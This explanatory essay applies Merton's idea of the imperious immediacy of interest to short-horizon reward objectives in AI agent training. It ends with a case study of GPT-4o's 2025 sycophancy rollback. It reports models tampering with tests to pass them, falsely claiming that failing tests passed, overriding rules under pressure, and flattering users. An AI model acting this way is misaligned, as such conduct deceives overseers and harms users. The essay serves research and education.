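# Imperious Immediacy of Interest and Short-Horizon Objectives in AI Agent Training

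## Merton's account of the imperious immediacy of interest

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" for cases in which someone wants the immediate result of an act so much that they do not consider its other effects. He introduced the phrase in 1936 in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an article in the *American Sociological Review*. It was one of his five explanations for why deliberate actions so often have results that the people taking them did not expect.

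The idea has a newer application in artificial intelligence. AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by writing code, searching the web or buying goods. Developers shape them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a user or an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that led to a high score more likely. The attempt is usually scored when it ends, but much of what the user cares about happens later or is something the score does not measure. The code may be impossible to maintain a month later, the purchase may turn out badly, or the agent may have deleted a file while doing the task.

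Such training does not necessarily produce Merton's fault, because an agent can neglect a consequence for several reasons, and only some of them involve the developers' scoring. Merton is more exact about these reasons than the everyday phrase "unintended consequences" suggests.

### The definition

Merton asked what stops people from anticipating the consequences of purposive action, meaning conduct with a motive and a choice between alternatives. The most obvious obstacle is ignorance, when the knowledge needed for a correct prediction does not exist or would take more time and effort to get than the person can spare. Another is error in appraising a situation or in choosing and carrying out an action. People commonly err by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Basic values are an obstacle when people feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences, and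 so don't consider them. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, was the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift built up wealth that then eroded its asceticism. Finally, a public prediction can turn out wrong because people hear it and change what they do.

Merton described the imperious immediacy of interest as a "paramount concern with the foreseen immediate consequences" that "excludes the consideration of further or other consequences of the same act". The actor need not lack knowledge, and no duty compels the act.

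In Merton's wording, the immediate consequences are *foreseen*, so the actor is right about what the act will achieve in the short run. The actor leaves the remaining consequences out of *consideration*, rather than weighing them and finding them tolerable. These are "further *or other*" consequences, so they include immediate side effects as well as delayed ones. A farmer who sprays a field to save this week's crop may exhaust the soil over ten years, and may also kill the neighbour's bees the same afternoon. Merton's idea covers both harms. Lengthening the period over which developers score an AI agent's work would therefore not fix the problem by itself, since the score could still leave out immediate side effects.

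### Why interest defeats calculation

Merton argued that intense interest in an outcome often prevents the careful calculation that would make success more likely. Strong concern with immediate satisfaction is, in his words, "a psychological generator of emotional bias", and the bias makes the actor's calculations lopsided or stops the actor from making them at all. He found this ironic because someone with a strong interest in an outcome has every reason to study the situation carefully. Economists built their "economic man" on that assumption, and Merton, following Weber, accepted that self-interest and thorough calculation are compatible. He held that interested action does not always involve rational calculation, but he also rejected the claim that reason has no influence on it.

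He then separated two standards of rationality. An act of this sort may be rational for the immediate goal, because it can be expected to reach it, but irrational for the person's life as a whole, because it defeats other things the person values that were not foremost at the time. Competence at the immediate task therefore does not prevent the second kind of irrationality. A very able actor may do more damage to its other values than a clumsy one, which is one reason to ask whether more capable AI models are less short-sighted.

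The article's most fanciful example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who traced the family to men carrying their mates into caves to satisfy their sexual drive out of God's sight. The men acted on an urgent physical need and created an institution without intending to. Merton also cites Adam Smith's investor, who puts capital where it earns most and thereby raises the revenue of the whole society, led by an "invisible hand" to an end he did not intend. He also mentions couples who practise birth control for economic reasons. Their decision changes the number of siblings in a family and the age gaps between them, which affects the children psychologically and socially. When enough couples do it, population growth changes too.

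Smith's investor fits Merton's definition much better than his explanation. Nothing in Smith's story requires agitation or bias, since the investor may calculate carefully and simply have no reason to think about national revenue. If Merton was right to include the case, a person, or conceivably a machine, can meet his definition without going through the emotional process he describes. This matters a good deal for AI, because the definition is easy to apply to AI systems but the emotional process may not occur in them.

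The investor also illustrates Merton's caveat, near the start of the article, that unforeseen results need not be bad. In his words, "undesired effects are not always undesirable effects". Neglecting other consequences is a fault in how someone decides, but on a given occasion it may do no harm, or even some good. Merton also warned against explaining any actual case by a single factor. A real decision may combine ignorance, a habit carried over from earlier successes and a pressing interest, so finding one of these does not rule out the others.

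It is hard to establish what people intended after they have acted, because they rationalise. Merton's example was a rider who was thrown by his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. Language models also produce fluent explanations of their actions, and these deserve the same suspicion.

### Later criticism

Sociologists have cited the five-part list for ninety years with little debate. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reviewed how later writers used it. Some accepted the list, some extended it, and others incorporated it into their own schemes, changed its subject or replaced it with another author's classification. They seldom referred to one another, so refinements did not accumulate and loose restatements went largely uncorrected.

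In Econlib's online encyclopedia, Rob Norton explains the imperious immediacy of interest as wanting a result so much that one "purposefully chooses to ignore" the unintended effects. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that drugs be effective as well as safe. Norton says this requirement has delayed new medicines by years and led to deaths, and that regulators and legislators now foresee this harm and accept it. His example therefore doesn't fit Merton's definition, which describes people who have not considered the other consequences.

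The political scientist Frank de Zwart provided terms for this difference in 2015. Unanticipated effects are always unintended, but people often foresee an effect they do not want and act anyway. De Zwart calls such effects "permitted outcomes". A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, does not intend its side effects but expects them and judges the treatment worthwhile. De Zwart also cites government decisions. Officials who designed China's one-child policy anticipated a shortage of girls, and American presidents escalated in Vietnam after specialists had told them in detail what was likely to follow. Calling these results "unintended consequences" suggests that they came as a surprise, which excuses the people who foresaw them.

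De Zwart held Merton partly responsible for the confusion. The 1936 article used "unanticipated" almost throughout, but Merton's later and far more widely read *Social Theory and Social Structure* used "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably. Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, finds that speakers in the US Congress used the looser phrase "unintended consequences" fewer than a hundred times per Congress up to the 1990s and more than a thousand times in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010. By then they generally meant that a policy would backfire in a way anyone could predict, which is nearly the opposite of what Merton meant.

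De Zwart and Faust disagree about what kind of action Merton mainly studied. Faust thinks Merton's subject was typically the combined effect of many uncoordinated individual acts, as in Smith's market, while De Zwart thinks Merton was mainly interested in formally organised action. Merton allowed for both, but he said that organised action gives the analyst a better opportunity because an organisation ordinarily states its purpose and procedure. De Zwart's reading is the better one. Training an AI agent is among the most explicit forms of organised action, because somebody has written down, often in code, exactly what will count as success.

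### Three questions to put to a case

Merton did not offer a test, but his definition and de Zwart's correction yield one. For any case of apparent short-sightedness, in a person or a machine, it is worth asking:

1. Was some immediate result paramount for the actor?
2. Could the actor have foreseen the other consequences?
3. Did concern with the immediate result keep the actor from considering those other consequences?

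If the answer to the second question is no, that suggests ignorance, and perhaps error. If the actor considered the other consequences and carried on, the result is one of de Zwart's permitted outcomes, and any criticism should be about the actor's priorities. A case fits Merton's account fully only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

With AI agents, each question needs a different kind of evidence. A developer can usually say what the training rewarded, although this does not settle what the agent came to pursue. To find out whether an agent could have foreseen some damage, a researcher can describe the situation to the same model without giving it a task to finish, and check whether the answer mentions the danger. The question about crowding out is much harder, because it requires a comparison in which the agent's knowledge stays the same while the strength of its motivation towards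 the immediate result changes. A researcher who observes only one finished agent cannot separate the influence of its training objective from everything else that shaped it. An experimenter who trains two otherwise identical agents, one on an early score and one on a later score, can show that the scoring changed the behaviour, but may still not know whether the agent never considered the later consequences or considered them and gave them no weight.

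### Where the analogy strains

Merton's explanation relies on emotion, and it is far from obvious that a language model has anything like it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the comparison some support, in a limited sense. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the network's internal activity on those stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then tracked these patterns while the model worked on programming tasks that could not be completed honestly.

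Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. The model cheated more when the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern and less when they strengthened the one for "calm". Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it.

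Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and stress that these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything. In the network's activity they found patterns relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing at the time, but no lasting mood. They trace these patterns largely to pretraining, when a model learns to predict human text, although later training changes how readily each one appears. So even if desperation in a model works somewhat like Merton's emotional bias, finding it would not show that scoring each task had caused it.

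A second experiment bears more directly on the idea that pressure shuts out thought. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal pattern that marks a task as going badly. They derived it from stories about everyday tasks, none of which involved cheating. In the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, and barely changed in runs where it did not cheat. On one impossible coding task, the unaltered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern from the model's internal activity reduced this to 39%, so the pattern helps cause the cheating.

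But Qwen recognised equally well that the tests contradicted each other when the researchers turned the pattern up or down by a moderate amount. The vector changed how long it kept trying honest repairs before it edited the test. When the researchers subtracted twice as much, cheating disappeared, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed, so its foresight had hardly recovered. The result also does not carry over neatly to other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the pattern was strong in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. This is decent evidence that something like pressure can push a model towards a forbidden shortcut, but weak evidence for Merton's mechanism, in which the actor neglects to make the calculation.

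Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, attribute what they call agentic pressure entirely to the agent's situation and reject the psychological reading. The pressure builds as the permitted ways of reaching a goal become difficult or disappear. In one of their set-ups, a rule forbids flights but the user's deadline can only be met by flying, so the agent should refuse. Two agents that run on the same model can come under different pressure because their histories and resources differ. The Qwen experiment suggests that the situation cannot be the full explanation, since the researchers changed the model's internal state and kept the task the same. Jiang and Tang's description of what agents do under pressure is better supported. The more capable agents recognise the rule, override it and construct a justification. Such an agent has given the matter some consideration,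 so its decision looks more like one of de Zwart's permitted outcomes than an oversight.

Merton's actor betrays values that the actor holds, which makes the act irrational for the person's life as a whole. This account is also difficult to apply to AI agents because they may hold no such values. If nothing in an agent's training gave weight to next month's maintenance costs, ignoring them defeats none of its own aims. Current models are trained to be honest and to care for users, so many of them plausibly hold values they could betray by pursuing an immediate result, but this has to be established for each case.

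The people who set the objective certainly have wider aims, so the objective they choose should be distinguished from the agent's behaviour. A *short-horizon objective* is a training objective that leaves out consequences arriving after the attempt has ended or after somebody has rated it. *Short-sighted behaviour* is an agent's neglect of later or other consequences that it could have considered, whatever the cause. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021)* similarly distinguishes the person who sets a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted, from the system that optimises it, and adds that the outcome can be one that neither intended. Its example is an online platform that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and left many users addicted and worse off. The software did what its objective rewarded, so if anyone here resembles Merton's actor, it is the company, which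 wanted satisfied users but attended to the number it could raise at once.

Merton's account arguably fits developers better than it fits their agents. Developers have a full set of values, and they have pressing interests, with the usual human feelings, in a release date or a rising metric. The three questions still apply to them. A team that skips a long trial for lack of time may be acting from what Merton called ignorance, since he counted scarcity of time among the reasons people act on incomplete information. A team that knew of the danger and shipped the product anyway has permitted the outcome. *That's important, but (2023)*, a study of how computer scientists think about the effects of their research, deliberately includes consequences that researchers "could have foreseen" but may not have addressed. It also quotes a warning that vague talk of unintended consequences lets people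 "abdicate responsibility" for foreseeable results.

The designer's fault and the agent's can occur separately. An agent may ignore a side effect even when its developers chose the objective carefully, because they could not write down everything that mattered. Developers who have thought hard about the long run may also shorten an agent's horizon because they fear what it might do to reach distant goals.

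## How a training objective sets an agent's horizon

Each cycle of reinforcement learning begins with a task, such as a bug report and the program it concerns. The agent works in turns, writing text or a command and then reading the response from its *environment*, the files, programs or web pages it can act on. When the attempt ends, a grader converts the result into a number, the *reward*. For coding tasks the grader is usually a suite of tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The training algorithm then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.

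*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO, a common training algorithm, assigns credit to a model's actions. The model tries the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every action within an attempt receives that attempt's credit, whether or not it contributed to the result. An action's consequences can affect training only by changing a reward, so the agent's horizon depends a good deal on when rewards arrive and how developers add them up.

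### Returns, discounting and horizons

Sutton and Barto set out the standard definitions in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. An *episode* is one bounded attempt, after which the environment resets and the next episode starts independently of how the last one ended. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, and training tries to make it as large as possible on average. A *discount factor* g, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The return is then

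G = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

with terms continuing until the episode's last step.

When the discount factor g is 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call the agent "myopic". When g is 1, every reward in the episode counts in full. For values in between, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1−g), which is 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99. This gives the rule of thumb that an agent's *horizon*, meaning how long after an action its consequences can still change the score, is about 1/(1−g) steps. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) applies the rule in reverse, setting g to 1 − 1/t for an agent that should plan t steps ahead. The weights fade gradually rather than dropping to zero at the horizon. When g is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

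A longer horizon does not always lead to a better choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50g − 50g², where g is the discount factor. The left branch is better when g is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, but the right branch is better between those values, because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted more heavily. If an action's benefits arrive before its harms, lengthening a very short horizon may therefore make the agent's choices worse before it makes them better.

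### Where later consequences drop out

Discounting gives a consequence less influence the later it arrives. Rewards that would arrive after an episode ends have no influence, because they are left out of the sum of rewards the agent is trained to maximize. Consequences can also be left out when someone rates the work before its results are known.

In current agent training, the episode boundary usually sets the horizon. As Jiang, Li and colleagues note, developers who train on automatically checkable results typically give a single reward at the end of the episode, with a discount factor of 1. Delay within the episode then doesn't reduce the reward's value, but anything that happens after the boundary has a weight of zero. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, escaping after a thousand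 steps is worth as much as escaping after ten, so the robot has no incentive to hurry.

An agent's horizon depends on what counts as a step and where the episode ends, as well as on the discount factor, so even a discount factor of 1 can go with a very short horizon. Chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores their answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each score covers a whole response, usually with a discount factor of 1. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes such training, when used for conversations, as effectively setting the discount factor to 0. Both descriptions are right because the episode ends when the response does, so the 1 applies to the words within a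 response and the 0 to the rest of the conversation.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the span of time beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, it cannot penalise the model for anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter. The episode's length limits what training rewards, but a model may still acquire longer-range aims. The agents in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) kept exploring even when their objective gave later episodes no weight.

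An early rating differs from an early episode boundary because the rater can consider the future, and people usually do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions a buyer who chooses between two cars partly by how well each will age. A rating made this way includes a forecast of later results. If the forecast is wrong, perhaps because the agent described its own work too favourably, training rewards the impression of a good result. Extending the episode does not help if the rating still comes before the outcome. Delaying the rating might help, and researchers have tried this with simulated shopping advisers.

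### A quick patch and a clean change

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. A quick patch is certain to pass today's tests, but it tangles the code, so each of four later tasks has only a 0.6 chance of success. A clean change touches more of the program, so it has only a 0.95 chance of passing today, but each later task then has a 0.8 chance of success. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every success.

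| What the return includes | Quick patch | Clean change |
|---|---|---|
| Today's task only | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Today's task and one later task | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| All five tasks | 3.40 | 4.15 |
| All five, with a discount factor of 0.5 between tasks | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| All five, with a discount factor of 0.1 between tasks | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The patch gains 0.05 today, and the clean change gains 0.2 on each of the four later tasks. If g is the discount factor between tasks, the clean change wins whenever 0.2 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) is more than 0.05, which is true when g is above about 0.2. Discounting alone therefore favours the patch only if developers value the next task at less than about a fifth of today's. Ending the episode after the first task favours the patch at any discount factor, because the later gains are never counted.

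That factor applies from one task to the next, but algorithms normally discount at every step. If each task takes 50 steps, a factor of 0.99 per step becomes 0.61 between tasks, and the clean change still has the higher return. Lowering the per-step factor slightly, to 0.95, reduces the factor between tasks to 0.08, and the patch then has the higher return.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Even if the agent could predict the later trouble when asked, training on one task at a time would slowly make patches more common, because the clean change fails one time in twenty and the patch never fails.

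In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) moved the episode boundary while training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on tasks including the puzzle games Sokoban and Minesweeper and a simulated web shop. Ordinary training scored every attempt separately. Their method, LaMer, gave the model up to three successive attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure, and credited actions in one attempt with success in the next. The value of a success fell by 40% with each additional attempt.

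On Minesweeper, the best agent with ordinary training solved 52.0% of boards at the first attempt and 55.1% within three. The agent trained with LaMer solved 44.1% at the first attempt but 74.4% within three. In the web shop, the LaMer agent was also behind at the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) and well ahead by the third (89.1% against 75.2%). It had apparently learned to use early attempts to gather information. In Sokoban, where the player sees the whole board from the start, the LaMer agent did no worse at the first attempt and still did better by the third.

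LaMer changed more than the boundary, since its model also learned to use its notes from earlier attempts. Runs that varied only the discount factor applied between attempts give a cleaner comparison. The best value was about 0.6 for Sokoban and the web shop and about 0.9 for Minesweeper. So the horizon affected what the model learned, but the longest one was not always the best.

### When a short horizon does no harm

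Sutton and Barto point out that if each action affects only its own immediate reward, maximising each reward separately also maximises their sum. Few real tasks meet this condition, but maximising the score at each step can still work if that score rises and falls with the chance of final success.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to train a model for long mathematical reasoning. The model works on a problem for up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), writes a summary, discards everything else and starts a new round from the summary. Training rewards each round only for the correctness of its own answer, not for helping later rounds, which the researchers call a myopic reward. Even so, accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40% with a single round's budget to nearly 70% with about half a million tokens. Some of that gain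 came from working in rounds rather than from the training, since at 192,000 tokens the untrained model reached 56.7% with the same procedure, compared with 66.3% for the trained one.

The short horizon works here because a round that gets nearer to the right answer generally also leaves a better summary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the approach encourages the model to explore an idea that makes the present answer worse but would help several rounds later. The coding example fails the condition for the same reason, since the option that scores better now has worse prospects.

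A short horizon is also harmless if the grader correctly anticipates later value. Knox and colleagues analyse a score called the *optimal advantage*, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action and then acts optimally, minus the return it can expect if it acts optimally from the start. The best action always scores 0 and any worse action scores below 0. In the coding example, the clean change would score 0 and the patch 3.40 − 4.15 = −0.75. An agent trained on the first task alone would then learn to prefer the clean change, because the score already accounts for the other four tasks. Knox and colleagues prove that with such a score the greedy choice is optimal whatever the discount factor. MONA, a safety method that deliberately shortens the agent's horizon, similarly depends on approval that accounts for later value.

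Real graders only approximate this score. The damage from their errors depends on the total score around each loop, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started. If that total is positive, an agent that maximises the long-run sum of its scores does better by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

### Scoring the means as if they were the end

Marklund and colleagues show that a small error is enough, using an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a means worth −1, and an end worth a large amount, such as 20. The agent must pass through the means to reach the end, and from the end it returns to the common state for a long wait. It can also stay at the means for any number of steps. The designers want the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future.

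If the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, an average of about 0.19 per step. Suppose a grader recognises that the means leads somewhere valuable and scores it 1 instead of −1. The grader's scores now average about 0.21 per step over a full cycle, but 1 per step if the agent stays at the means. An agent that maximises the score therefore stays there for ever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of a state's reward with its future value causes this failure if the end is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

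An agent in this position has an objective with no time limit, though it looks short-sighted, as if it were absorbed in an intermediate success. A one-step horizon would have avoided the problem. From the means, moving on scores 20 and staying scores 1, so an agent that cared only about the next score would move on. The problem arises because the score already anticipates the future and the objective then adds up the future again. Optimal advantage avoids this because no action scores above zero, so waiting in a promising place earns nothing.

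Behaviour like that in the three-state example has occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave high scores for being on the way to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with compulsive habits. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward favours these short exercises, and cured patients stop coming, the AI scores highest by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A provider would presumably notice and correct that fault, but the AI might then pursue another intermediate goal instead. Sutton and Barto give the traditional advice for such cases, which is to reward a chess program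 only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose.

### Why long horizons are costly

Following that advice leaves the agent with a single reward at the end, and the agent learns less from that reward as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It will complete 36% of 20-step tasks but only 8% of 50-step tasks. If it attempts each 50-step task eight times, all eight attempts will fail on about half the tasks, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

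Luck also accumulates over the five tasks. If later successes are independent, one run of the clean change does better than one run of the quick patch by 0.75 on average, but the patch still finishes ahead in about 16% of such comparisons and ties in about 25%. More attempts would average out the luck, but each takes five tasks' worth of computing. Running attempts in sequence also slows training, and LaMer took about twice as long as ordinary training on the same number of attempts. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* deals with the shortage of data by starting with a short horizon and extending it as the agent gains experience.

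The hardest problem is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier action caused a later result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in language models. When developers first trained chat models on human feedback, a response was about 500 tokens long. An agent's attempt at a task now commonly takes 10 to 100 turns or more and can exceed 100,000 tokens, and it is often scored only once, at the end. If a mistaken command at turn 3 ruins the attempt, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty.

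Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the effect on a small model learning household tasks in a text-based simulator. Trained with GRPO, the model succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks, which need at most four steps, and 53.5% of long ones, which need more than seven. At the worst point, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations were credited in one attempt and penalized in another. They also report that more than 73% of attempts gave no learning signal. That overstates the waste, because GRPO learns from a failure when another attempt in the group succeeds. But it cannot distinguish a failure that nearly finished the task from one that achieved nothing, and between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal before failing.

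When Wang and colleagues gave the model credit for reaching milestones, such as picking up the right object, success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%. The model and the tasks were the same, so the difficulty of longer tasks cannot by itself explain the earlier result. Rewarding milestones does revive the danger that an agent will treat means as ends. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by rewarding coding agents for changes in progress. An agent gains reward when it first views a relevant file or a failing test starts to pass, and loses reward when a passing test starts to fail. Rereading a file earns nothing, and an agent that breaks a feature in order to repair it incurs the penalty before the reward. These methods help a model learn from a long episode without lengthening the episode, so whatever happens to the code after the last test run still has no effect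 on the reward.

Rewarding an early action for its later benefits can also make training worse. Wu and colleagues scored each summary by how often the next round solved the problem, which extended the summary's horizon by one round. A model trained only on this reward was no better than the original, and adding it to the usual reward gave worse results than the usual reward alone. The researchers suspect that faithful summaries received zero because the problems were too hard to solve in one more round.

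Zhang describes an experiment that would determine how much credit an action deserves for the outcome. The experimenter returns to the exact situation before the action, substitutes a different action, runs the rest of the attempt under the same conditions, and compares the average results. A transcript alone may not show even whether the action helped or hurt, because facts missing from it could make either answer true. Developers can run the experiment many times on restored copies of a code repository, but not on a business that made a purchase three months ago.

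## The GPT-4o update trained on users' ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI added a new reward to ChatGPT's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Within days it withdrew the resulting model because it flattered people. These ratings are *immediate feedback*, which people give at the end of an interaction, before they know its results. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to resign can approve of the answer at once, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

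### From the new reward to the rollback

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI updated the model every few months, combining many small training changes that engineers had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, or compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals determine which answers become more common.

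OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail what went wrong. OpenAI believes that adding the thumbs data, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. The thumbs data had looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer.

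An added reward can do this even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.62. If they make up half, the candid answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. The two answers tie when the ratings make up 40% of the total, so a small increase in weight near that point can change which answer training favours.

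The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff who tried the model by hand were less happy, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the checks required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the good test results against a few people's impressions and decided to launch the update.

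The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

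### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

Besides adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each "may have played a part" in the model's flattery when combined. A proper test would have trained two versions that differed only in the ratings reward and compared how much they flattered users, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test.

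Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that after the rollback, several teams examined what went into the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion agrees with OpenAI's published view and is firmer, though the teams still reached it after the fact.

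The reward added in April can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Users' preferences may still be a large part of the explanation, because they had entered GPT-4o's training earlier by another route. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models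 side by side.

OpenAI's phrase "short-term feedback" also doesn't fully fit the timing. Users complained loudly within two days, so the complaints that led OpenAI to reverse the update came almost as quickly as the ratings that had favoured it. A user may enjoy one warm answer and recognise the pattern only after seeing the same praise given to an absurd business plan. OpenAI could therefore have found some of what it missed right away by testing directly for flattery.

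### Merton's questions, for the model and for the company

For the model, the evidence bears mostly on the first of Merton's three questions, whether an immediate result was paramount. The reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was a short-horizon objective because it measured a user's reaction to an answer, not what happened to the user later. But the other reward signals remained in place, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o came to pursue approval or only learned a style that had been rewarded.

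If asked in the abstract, a model of that generation could presumably explain why it is unwise to encourage an angry person to act immediately, though OpenAI does not report asking it. GPT-4o's answers were short-sighted, but there is no evidence of Merton's mechanism, in which a strong drive for approval would have kept the model from considering such harms. The behaviour does not require such a drive, because training could make flattery more common even in a model that predicted the harm perfectly, as with the quick patches in code.

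OpenAI fits Merton's description better. It attributes the launch to positive signals from users who had tried the model. It could also have foreseen the problem, since it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and, according to the Wall Street Journal report, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

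Whether the desire for a popular update kept OpenAI from *considering* the danger depends on what its staff had noticed before the launch, and published accounts differ on this. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. On that account, the decision-makers weighed a vague unease against firm numbers and never properly considered the specific harm, which is close to Merton's case. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch knew this, they considered the harm and accepted the risk, and the result was what de Zwart calls a permitted outcome.

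OpenAI had precise figures for how much users liked the update but none for how much it flattered them. Merton expected this kind of lopsided calculation from people with a pressing interest. OpenAI's earlier success with user signals may also have misled it, so the launch probably combined a pressing interest with what Merton called error.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

OpenAI's explanation depends on people giving high ratings to answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the *Science* version, which has the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

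The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

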